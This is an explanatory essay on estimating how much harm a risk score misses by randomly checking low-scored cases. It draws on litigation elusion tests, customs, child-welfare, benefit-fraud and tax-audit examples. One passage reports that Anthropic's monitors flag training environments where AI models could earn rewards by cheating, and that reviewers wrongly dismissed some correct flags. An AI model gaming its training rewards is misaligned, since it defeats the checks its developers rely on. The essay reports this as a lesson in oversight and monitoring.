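About 10,000 checks, twice the agency's entire review capacity, would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful case. Its estimate of recall would still be rough. If reviewers found three harmful cases, the average expected from 300 misses, the 95% range would be about 60 to 870 misses, which would put recall anywhere from 45% to 92%. The agency would need roughly 180,000 checks to estimate recall to within five percentage points.

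When a harm is rare, a modest random sample of low-scored cases can reveal that a risk score is disastrous, but finding no harm in the sample doesn't establish that the score is good. An agency that checks 1,000 cases and finds nothing would be wrong to announce that its score is safe.

### Checking some scores more than others

The agency can find more harm with the same number of checks by dividing the bin into bands of scores, or *strata*, and sampling each one separately. Suppose half of the 300 misses are in the top tenth of the bin, just under the cutoff. If the agency made all 1,000 checks there, its chance of finding at least one miss would rise from 26% to 78%. But it would learn nothing about the other nine-tenths of the bin, where the remaining 150 misses are. Those are the score's worst mistakes, because they are harmful cases that received some of the lowest scores.

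A sensible compromise is to check every band but some more heavily than others. The agency then has to weight its finds:

estimated misses = sum of 1/*π* over the harmful cases found

Here *π* is the chance that the lottery would pick that case. Suppose the agency makes 5,000 checks in the top tenth and 5,000 in the rest. The chance of a check is about 1 in 20 for a case in the top tenth and about 1 in 179 for a case in the rest. If reviewers find eight harmful cases in the top tenth and one in the rest, the estimate is 8 × 20 + 1 × 179, or about 340 misses.

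An analyst who found nine misses in 10,000 checks but forgot the weights would estimate about 900 misses in the whole bin. Lohr similarly warns in *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov* that deliberately oversampling large shops is a good way to estimate a city's retail sales only if the statistician uses the weights.

In this example, the one harmful case found in the lower band adds more to the estimate than the other eight combined. Without that case, the estimate would be 160, and with a second one from the same band it would be about 520. Splitting the checks evenly between the two bands finds about eight harmful cases on average, compared with three for a uniform sample of the same size, but it doesn't make the estimate of total misses more precise.

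The estimate is most precise when each case's chance of a check is proportional to the square root of its band's elusion rate. Cases in the top tenth are nine times as likely to be harmful as the others, so each should get three times the chance of a check, which puts 2,500 checks in the top tenth and 7,500 below it. The margin of error is then only about a tenth smaller than with a uniform sample, and the agency has to guess the elusion rates before measuring them. If it has no good guess, a uniform sample loses little precision and is easier to explain.

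### Press's square-root rule

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, arrived at a square root from a different problem, finding a wrongdoer in a crowd with the fewest checks. Press assumed that there is exactly one wrongdoer, that the screeners know each person's probability of being the wrongdoer, and that a check always reveals the truth. The screeners do not remember whom they have checked, so they may check the same person again.

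Let *p* be a person's probability of being the wrongdoer and *q* the chance that any given check falls on that person. If that person is the wrongdoer, finding them takes 1/*q* checks on average. The expected number of checks is the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone, which is smallest when *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*. Scientific American's *Face Value* explains that someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would therefore get three times as many screenings.

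Suppose one of 100 travellers is a wrongdoer, and 10 of the travellers are each nine times as likely to be that person as each of the other 90. Choosing people uniformly at random takes 100 checks on average to find the wrongdoer. Screening in direct proportion to risk also takes 100, because the screeners keep rechecking the same innocent high-risk people. The square-root rule, which screens people in proportion to the square root of their risk, takes 80.

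If the screeners could keep a list and check each person once, starting with the riskiest, they would need only about 31 checks. Press calls this the authoritarian strategy and considers cases where practical or moral reasons rule it out. An airport may be such a case, because the same travellers pass through many times and no screener remembers them. Vieira illustrates this lack of memory with a cook searching a cookbook for a half-remembered recipe who can't recall which ones they have already tried.

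Most agencies do know which files they have reviewed, so the rule doesn't fit their problem. It also requires accurate probabilities, which Scientific American calls "a tall order". Agencies check low-scored cases because they doubt those probabilities. Press's extension to imperfect checks is more useful. If a check recognises the wrongdoer only with probability *s*, the best *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*/*s*. Of two equally risky people, the one whose wrongdoing is harder to spot should get more checks.

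### Deterrence

Random checks can also deter cheating. Without such checks, someone who knows that low-scored cases are never reviewed and how to keep a score low can ignore the penalty. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so it's zero however large the fine is.

A small, constant chance of review restores some deterrence. With 1,000 random checks, each case in the low-score bin has about a 0.1% chance of review, so a $50,000 fine has an expected cost of about $50. That might deter someone from cheating for $20 but not for $1,000. To deter a $1,000 fraud with the same fine, the agency would need to check 2% of the bin, or about 20,000 cases, even if reviewers caught every fraud they saw.

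The threat of a random check is greater for repeat offenders. Someone who cheats 100 times has about a 10% chance of at least one check, and the agency can reopen earlier cases after it finds one fraud. The threat doesn't deter people who make honest mistakes or have never heard of the checks.

Random selection also makes a score harder to game. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, worried that importers could learn which declarations a customs model flags. Their method therefore switches to random inspections when the model has recently performed poorly, since the cause might be an attack. The reasoning is plausible, but they tested the method on old declarations, so importers could not react to it and the test could not measure deterrence.

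### Elusion tests in American lawsuits

Tax and benefit agencies also draw random samples, and online platforms use them to estimate how much harmful content people see. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. A company with millions of files searches them by keyword or with a trained model, and its lawyers read what the search returns. The files it doesn't return, which lawyers call the *null set*, correspond to the low-score bin. Lawyers have argued unusually openly about random checks of these files, because each side has good reason to challenge the other's search.

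In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), a case about the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder, the two sides agreed on a keyword search but not on what should follow it. The drug company proposed to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents that the search had not returned. The company's proposal had the same weakness as relying on complaints, because the plaintiffs would have had to suspect that documents were missing without having seen them.

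Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample. The company had argued that it would be expensive but had offered no evidence, and Johnston expected the cost to be small for a case of that size. In the order, he also considered why a party would resist such a cheap test. It might reveal missing documents, and the party might then have to pay to find the rest. Agencies that use a triage score have much the same incentive to avoid sampling, but they usually have no opponent who can take them to a judge.

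The order required 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2%, which means sampling about 2,400 documents however large the null set is. That sample can be too small. If lawyers find no relevant documents in it, a null set of one million could still contain about 1,250.

A sample of almost the same size caused a dispute in a patent case about fans. Favro recounts in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* that Deal Genius drew 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones. That is an elusion rate of 0.08%, which implies roughly 490 missed documents, with a 95% range from about 60 to 1,800. O2COOL then asked for one more search, using two people's names. The search returned 28 documents, all relevant, and none had been in the sample.

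A sample of that size had about an 89% chance of including none of those 28 documents, so Favro, the court-appointed special master, was wrong to think their absence raised questions about the sample's reliability. The two finds had already implied that hundreds were missing. Favro was still right to order Deal Genius to review the results of a further search, because a random sample can estimate how many documents are missing, but a targeted search can find them with much less review.

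Favro's other criticism is stronger. Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, including years of email the court had not asked for. Adding irrelevant documents to a null set lowers its elusion rate without recovering any of the relevant documents that were missed. A triage agency could lower its own rate the same way, by scoring many obviously harmless cases.

### Low elusion, poor recall

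Whether 490 missed documents is a lot depends on how many Deal Genius found. Its repeated search had produced 54, which would put recall at about 10%. Deal Genius had also handed over more than 2,000 documents since the official end of fact-finding, and counting those puts recall at about 80%, although the elusion rate is 0.08% in both cases.

ACEDS gives a cleaner example in the second part of its article on sample sizes. Reviewers check 383 documents from a null set of 100,000 and find five relevant ones, so the search probably missed between 400 and 3,000. Recall is at least 91% if the search had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 57% if it had found only 4,000.

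The uncertainty is greatest when relevant documents are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 500,000 documents, about 2% of them relevant. A sample of 1,500 from the null set contains 10 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.67%. Recall is about 67%, with a 95% range of 41% to 83%. Several of the article's authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but they still advise lawyers to report the whole range.

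Some lawyers prefer a simple pass-or-fail test, in which a search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm (2017) calculated in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that a test designed to catch recall below 70% would fail most searches unless their recall was above 94%. The million-case agency would have the same problem. To show recall of at least 50%, it would need about 4,300 checks that all found nothing. Although its true recall is 70%, it would pass only 28% of the time.

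One borderline document can also decide a pass-or-fail test, and reviewers who know that nearly everything in the pile is irrelevant may lean towards marking it irrelevant too. Dimm instead proposes sampling from all the documents, found and discarded together, and stopping early if the result is clear. For a target of about 75% recall, reviewers draw documents until they have 25 relevant ones. The search passes if it had found at least 24 of those and fails if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise the reviewers continue, up to 400 relevant documents. The first stage takes about 250 reviews if one document in ten is relevant, but about 25,000 if one in a thousand is, as in the agency's case.

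An elusion test that covers only unread documents also misses relevant documents that a person read and wrongly rejected, because they aren't in the null set. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, studied this problem in an Irish lawsuit. According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, elusion samples alone sometimes overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points, and in one instance they gave 94% when a broader sample gave 65%. The article also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the two approaches gave 100% and 64%.

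The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but its reasoning is sound and courts have accepted it. In lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices, judges required separate samples of the documents reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected and those they had never read. An agency that wants to know its overall recall should likewise recheck some of the cases its reviewers cleared.

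### Customs inspections in three countries

An agency can also use random checks to improve its score, because they add verdicts on cases the score would never have selected. This is normally hard to test because agencies have verdicts only on the cases they chose to inspect, a problem known as selective labels. Kim and colleagues avoided it by using records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T, where customs officers had inspected nearly all imports.

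They simulated what would have happened if officers had inspected far fewer imports. Each week, a model scored the new imports and the simulated officers inspected some of them. The model learned only from those results, as it would in practice. The inspection rate began at 100% and fell by ten points a week until it reached 10%. One version inspected only the highest-scoring goods. Another used 90% of its inspections on those goods and chose the rest at random, so random inspections eventually covered 1% of all imports.

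The table gives the extra tax each version collected at the end of the simulation, as a share of the most that inspecting 10% of goods could have raised.

| Country | Period | Share of imports that were fraudulent | High scores only | 90% high scores, 10% random |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| M | 2013–2016 | 1.6% | 60% | 62% |
| N | 2013–2017 | 4.1% | 83% | 84% |
| T | 2015–2019 | 8.2% | 16% | 57% |

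The gains in M and N are too small to matter much. In T, relying on high scores alone worked very badly. Trade patterns there had changed (for example, one category of goods began to come mainly from a different country), and the model kept selecting importers already in its data. Over five years, its selections covered 1,392 importers, while the exploratory inspections alone covered 8,744. The mixed strategy caught more than twice as many frauds as high scores alone and collected about three times as much revenue.

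That benefit came mainly from retraining the model. Very little came directly from the exploratory inspections, which found fraud in only about 6% of goods, less than the average for all imports. Of the goods that only the mixed strategy's model had scored highly enough to inspect, 36% were fraudulent, compared with 6% of those that only the high-score strategy inspected.

One importer in T had made 59 declarations since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and none had been inspected in the simulation. In August 2017 an exploratory inspection caught a fraud, and the retrained model then flagged later ones. The strategy of inspecting only high-scored cases never caught this importer.

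Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the random inspections with inspections of goods that the model was unsure about, chosen to be varied and potentially valuable. This raised revenue in T only from 57% to 58% of the maximum, and in M random inspections did about as well. The small gain is probably not worth losing the unbiased estimate of missed fraud that random inspections give the agency. Inspecting entirely at random was far worse than any mixture, collecting 8% to 11% of the maximum revenue.

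### How much to inspect at random

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the experiment with a different model and a fourth African country, C. They varied the share of inspections chosen at random from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The overall inspection rate was 10%, except in M, where it was 2%.

The best share of inspections to choose at random was 10% in T and 20% in C. In the last year of data, the best mixture collected 61% of the possible revenue in T, compared with 9% for inspecting only high-scored cases, which was slightly worse than choosing every inspection at random. In C, the figures were 35% and 27%. Inspecting only high-scored cases was ahead there until 2018, so an agency that ran a short trial in C would have concluded that random inspections were a waste.

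In M and N, however, inspecting only high-scored cases worked best throughout, which contradicts the slight gains that Kim and colleagues found. Trade in those countries had changed less, so the model had less to learn from unfamiliar goods. Random inspection seems to reduce performance when conditions are stable but improve it greatly when they change.

Mai and colleagues tried to reduce that cost with a method that each week adjusts the share of checks chosen at random, based on recent precision and how much incoming goods differ from earlier ones. In T, the method brought in 54% of the possible revenue in the last year, much more than checking only high-scored goods. In M, it brought in 81%, well below the 93% from checking only high-scored goods. Its advantage was clearest among new importers in T, where it brought in 13% of the possible revenue, compared with 1% from checking only high-scored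 goods.

The results from T are strong evidence against retraining a score only on the cases it selected, but how much random checks help depends heavily on how common the harm is. A random inspection in T had about a 1 in 12 chance of finding fraud, so a few hundred inspections gave the model dozens of new examples of fraud. If the million-case agency used a tenth of its 5,000 reviews for random checks of low-scored cases, those checks would find about one harmful case for every 6.6 million cases the agency received.

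## What human reviewers overlook or dismiss

The estimates from random checks depend on reviewers recognising the harmful cases they open. Reviewers overlook some of these cases, probably most often among those with low scores, because harm is rarest there.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers attributed this to people giving up each search sooner after a long run of empty pictures.

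Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff argued that in many of these misses, people had noticed the target but answered "no" out of habit. Twenty people looked for a tool among other objects in 1,400 pictures, and half of them could press a key to reverse their last answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists would make the same mistake, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas the volunteers took less than three seconds on a picture.

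In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each added scan was read by one of 14 radiologists, who together missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 scans in a single session of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

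The two settings also differed in that the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. If anything, that should have made them less careful, so the rarity of cancer is the most likely explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar findings for US airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

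Reviewers may be most likely to miss the rarest kinds of harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they answer "yes", so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Rarity doesn't reliably make people worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean weak results went unpublished. Few studies tested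 targets rarer than 1%.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with pictures, which differ from reading a tax return. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As clear examples became rarer, they counted more borderline items as examples, which is the opposite error. An agency should therefore measure its own reviewers' miss rate instead of assuming it matches the radiologists' 30%.

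### What missed cases do to the estimates

If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful cases they open, the estimated elusion rate will be 30% too low. Suppose the million-case agency randomly checks 10,000 low-scored cases, about three of them harmful. Reviewers who recognise 70% of harm will report 2.1 of these on average, which gives an estimate of 210 misses instead of 300. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.7 corrects this. If reviewers find no harm in 1,000 checks, the same correction raises the upper limit from about 3,000 misses to about 4,300.

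The estimate of recall can still be right if reviewers miss the same share of harmful cases in the queue and the bin. If they miss 30%, they would find 490 of the 700 harmful cases in the queue, and the random checks would imply another 210 in the bin, so estimated recall would still be 70%. But the agency would be acting on only 490 of its 1,000 harmful cases.

Reviewers will probably miss more of the harm in the random checks than in the queue, because harm is far rarer in the checks. If they recognise 90% of harm in the queue and 70% in the checks, the score's recall could appear to be 630 of 840, or 75%, when it is actually 700 of 1,000, or 70%.

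False alarms raise the estimate, sometimes by much more than overlooked cases lower it. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless cases harmful, the 10,000 checks will produce about ten false finds as well as two real ones, and the estimate will jump to about 1,200 misses. A second reviewer can fix this by rechecking only the 12 finds, but someone would have to reread the other 9,988 cases to catch the harmful one that the reviewers overlooked.

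### Planted cases

Few remedies for the low-prevalence effect work well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several in a later study, including answering more slowly and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. This also caused more false alarms, but the method is still worth using for random checks, where a second reviewer can remove them.

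In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though how common a target was still mattered more than its reward. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and traced most misses to lapses of attention, so shorter sessions may be worth trying.

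An agency can measure how often its reviewers still miss problems by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with software that inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine audit. Their system did not tell radiologists that a scan was planted unless they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

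A few dozen planted cases give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss a problem. If reviewers miss 15 of 50, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Correcting for that range would raise the agency's estimate of 210 misses to between about 260 and 375, before allowing for chance variation in the random sample itself.

The planted cases also have to resemble the harm that reviewers would see in low-scoring cases. An agency mostly knows about harm that its score flagged, which may be easier to recognise, so planting those cases could overstate how well its reviewers detect harm. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this by including some earlier mammograms that radiologists had cleared, although a cancer was visible in hindsight. An agency could plant cases that came to light through complaints or earlier random checks.

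Planting known cases is better for measuring misses than for preventing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which planting such cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

### Hiding the score

A visible score can also sway the reviewer through *anchoring*, the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number seen beforehand. A reviewer may read an odd payment as a clerical error if the file is marked 3 out of 100, but as fraud if it is marked 90. When this happens, the random check partly repeats the score's mistake.

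Anchoring is one route to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem the tool did not flag, from errors of commission, such as acting on a false alarm. When reviewers randomly check low-scored cases, the danger is errors of omission.

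The remedy is *score-blind review*, in which reviewers judge a case without seeing its score. If the random checks arrive in a separate pile, reviewers will still know that almost all of them are harmless, so the agency can shuffle 1,000 random checks in with its 4,000 highest-scoring cases. Reviewers will then find harm in about one of every seven or eight files, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect.

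Even when the score is hidden, reviewers may guess which files scored low if the score depends on something obvious, such as an earlier complaint. Hiding the score can also deprive reviewers of information that they can't easily get from the file. An agency could let reviewers record a first verdict without the score, then show them the score before they make the final decision.

### Hotline workers and a faulty score

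The Allegheny County child abuse hotline offers evidence on how much a visible score sways professionals. In August 2016 the county began giving hotline workers a score of 1 to 20, based on government records on the family, to help them choose which calls to investigate. A software fault then replaced some inputs with zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals, each a call about one or more children.

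Workers often noticed that something was wrong. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The visits largely supported these choices, as investigators accepted more than half of the underscored referrals for services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate referrals with the highest scores, but they still overrode many scores that were too high.

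The score influenced which referrals workers investigated. They investigated about 45% both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose fewer with low or moderate scores and more with the highest.

This is good evidence that experienced people can catch a computing error, but the conditions were favourable. The workers could hear the allegation and open the correct records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. The study also treats the recalculated score as the right answer, so it can't show whether workers would notice a child in danger whose correctly calculated score was low.

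The Allegheny score probably misses some children at risk. It partly predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but some children at risk need a different kind of help, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They found cases that hotline workers treated as high risk but models trained to predict removal did not.

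### Scores shown only in the morning

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Teams there met in the morning or the afternoon to decide which referrals to investigate. After the tool launched in December 2021, only morning teams could see the score because of a technical limit. The data covered 129,479 observations from 2020 to 2023, each representing one child in one referral.

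The researchers report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, did not increase investigations of high-risk ones, and had less effect over time. In their main analysis, which used only 6,845 observations, investigations of referrals graded "low" fell by about 9 to 14 percentage points when teams used the score, while investigations of those graded "very low" showed no clear change.

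That analysis compares teams that chose to use the score with teams that chose not to. Comparing teams by whether the score was available is fairer, and shows a drop of only about 4 to 6 points in the two lowest grades. With the fullest set of controls, the drop for "very low" referrals could be due to chance.

The design is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but the researchers later acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different referrals. The study therefore offers tentative evidence that a low score can discourage investigation.

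Even a solid finding of fewer investigations would not show whether the teams avoided investigating harmless families or missed more abuse. Nobody investigates the families that the hotline screens out, so neither the Allegheny study nor Haim and Vaithianathan's can count the abuse in those families. Later referrals only hint at missed abuse, and in the second study they conflict. Use of the score was associated with a repeat referral rate within two years that was about 3 percentage points lower in one comparison and 5 points higher in another.

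Hospital records are more useful, because doctors treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which a similar tool led to fewer injuries reported by hospitals. This result suggests such scores can reduce harm overall, even if they also lead workers to dismiss some cases in which a child is in danger.

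### Correct alarms that reviewers dismiss

Reviewers can also dismiss a harmful case that the system correctly flagged. Anthropic trains its AI models partly in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and uses monitors to flag those where a model could earn the reward by cheating. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By the spring, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic did not publish the number of wrongly dismissed flags or the monitors' precision.

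When precision is low, reviewers can learn to dismiss flags. If 14% of flagged cases are harmful, a reviewer who dismisses every one unread will be right 86% of the time. At 1% precision, that rises to 99%. Investigating takes effort and may lead to an argument with whoever built the flagged item, while wrong dismissals seldom come to light. People who approve a coding agent's actions one by one face a similar temptation to skip the check.

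Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that experience reinforces the habit. The low-prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Nobody has shown that this happened at Anthropic, but the company is working to make its monitors more precise and is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

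Wrong dismissals also make the monitor look worse than it is. If the million-case agency's reviewers dismiss 210 of the 700 harmful cases in their queue, the monitor's recorded precision will be about 10% instead of 14%. Reviewers then have more reason to distrust the next flag, and a score retrained on their verdicts will rank similar cases lower.

Raising the cutoff would usually improve precision, but more harmful cases would fall below it. A better first step is for a second person to recheck a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first verdict. In this example, 210 of the 4,510 dismissed cases are harmful, so 100 rechecks would include about five harmful ones. The agency would need more than 15,000 random checks of the low-score bin to include as many harmful cases.

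## Benefit fraud and tax: who is checked and who is not

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gives Universal Credit cases a fraud score. It hides the score from its reviewers and mixes randomly chosen low-scored cases in with the high-scored ones. Universal Credit is a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment and repay it later. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

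Advances attract fraud because the department pays them quickly. Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that official auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98 million to £147 million, in the 18 months after applications went online. The department then required applicants to attend a face-to-face appointment, and later replaced these appointments with automated checks, including a machine-learning model.

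### From request to payment

The model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests. It uses data from each new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is high, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. According to the department's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the employee sees no risk rating and doesn't know that the model made the referral.

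A person decides only the requests that the model or another fraud control flags, although the department says a person always makes the decision. The assessment itself compares payment times for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically". Half of the automatically approved advances arrive on the day of the request, while the median delay for requests that the model flags and an employee approves is one day. A one-day delay is a modest burden for most people, but it can matter to someone with no money.

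### What the control group reveals

Employees also review a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk. The department combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests to form a control group, then compares the share of fraud in that group with the share among all the requests the model flagged. In 2024–25 the share among flagged requests was 2.9 times the share in the control group, which is the basis for the claim that the model is about three times as effective as random selection.

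The department most likely drew the same percentage of high-risk and low-risk requests, or weighted the results to restore the true mix. The control group would then represent all the requests the model scored. "Equal proportions" can't mean that flagged requests made up half of the group with no later correction, because the group's fraud rate would then be at least half the rate among flagged requests, and the model could appear at most twice as effective.

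On that reading, the published ratio reveals more than the department has spelled out. If the model flags a small share of requests, those it passes must be fraudulent about a third as often as those it flags. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a request is honest. The ratio also gives a simple formula for recall:

recall = 2.9 × share of requests flagged

If the model flags 2% of requests, it catches about 6% of the fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has not published the share of requests flagged. Its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the scale of use on the ground that disclosure could help criminals.

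The department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that employees had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, or about 2,300 a year. The table shows roughly what this would imply if the model scored 1.4 million requests a year.

| Share of flagged requests that are fraudulent | Requests flagged per year | Share of all requests flagged | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
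| 5% | 47,000 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 23,000 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 20% | 12,000 | 0.8% | 2% |

These figures are approximate because the 1.4 million is the number of advances paid, not requests scored, and the ratio of 2.9 comes from a single year. But recall would be well above 10% only if far fewer than one flag in twenty were correct. The model probably sends only a small part of the remaining fraud to a person.

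That doesn't make the model useless, because other controls also stop fraud. Schofield said these controls had prevented far more fraud than the model, whose direct savings were under £5 million in three years. The National Audit Office (NAO) put the savings at £4.4 million. When journalists asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, the department didn't say.

### No formal random enquiry programme

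In the letter, which Parliament published in January 2026, Schofield also conceded that "we do not have a formal random enquiry programme in place" to measure advances fraud. The department therefore could not give a precise figure, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). It estimated the fraud at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, down from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22.

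This is odd, because a random control group should be able to measure that. The sample may be large enough to show that flagged requests are worse than average but too small to estimate the average itself with much precision. The reviews may also be too light. An employee who has to decide within about a day could easily approve a false claim backed by convincing documents, and the claim would then be counted as honest. The department hasn't published the sample's size, the number of frauds in it or the fraud rate among low-scored requests, so outsiders can't tell which problem matters more.

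The department measures fraud and error across the wider benefit system by investigating a statistical sample of claims every year. It estimated from these samples that overpayments made up 9.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25, down from 12.4% the year before. It could presumably do the same for advances, although fully investigating each sampled request would cost more than the current review.

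### Older claimants and non-UK nationals

The fairness assessment compares groups by how often the model flagged them and how often employees then declined their requests. The figures below are relative to claimants aged 35 to 44, except in the last row, which compares non-UK nationals with UK nationals.

| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
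| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but was much less likely to be right when it flagged the older group. The figure of 49 for the oldest group is less informative than it looks, because these claimants made up only 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

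The evidence that the model flags too many older people for review is strong. If 10% of flags on people aged 35 to 44 are correct, a thousand reviews of that group would find 100 frauds, while a thousand reviews of people aged 55 to 65 would find 58. Moving some reviews to the younger group would probably find more fraud, though the gain would be smaller than this comparison implies, because the extra requests reviewed would have lower scores than those already flagged.

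The case is less clear for non-UK nationals. The NAO says the model over-referred them too, but its flags on them were about as accurate as its flags on UK nationals. If it were flagging people merely for being foreign, more of those flags should have been wrong. But employees decide which flags count as correct, and some honest foreign claimants may have more trouble producing the documents those employees ask for. Fraud rates by nationality among low-scored requests would help settle this.

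The department couldn't run the comparison for most other characteristics because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. It requires a response rate of at least 70%. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, even though age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test. It promised to retrain the model.

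### How the IRS selects returns

The IRS, the US tax agency, has a long-running programme of random audits, whereas the British department has no such programme for advances. The IRS also scores many individual returns using a secret formula, the Discriminant Function (DIF), which ranks them by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed.

The IRS calibrates its DIF risk scores with the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns, including ones that DIF would rank low. It began with returns for 2001, replacing a similar programme dating from the 1960s. The IRS uses the sample to learn what mistakes look like on returns it would otherwise have accepted. The sample is also the main basis for estimating the individual tax gap.

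Most audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes, begin with a separate system that compares claims with other records and flags likely errors, such as a child who may not qualify. The IRS then conducts most of these audits by post, which is cheap.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for 2014. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range comes from two ways of allowing for errors in the race estimates, one that tends to understate the gap and one that tends to overstate it.

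Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the tax credit, but most of the gap arose because the IRS audited Black claimants much more often than other claimants.

### Choosing what to predict

The selection system had no record of taxpayers' race, so it couldn't use it. The disparity came largely from what the IRS was trying to find. Suppose the agency can audit 1,000 returns and has two kinds to choose from.

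| | Simple returns | Returns with business income |
|---|---:|---:|
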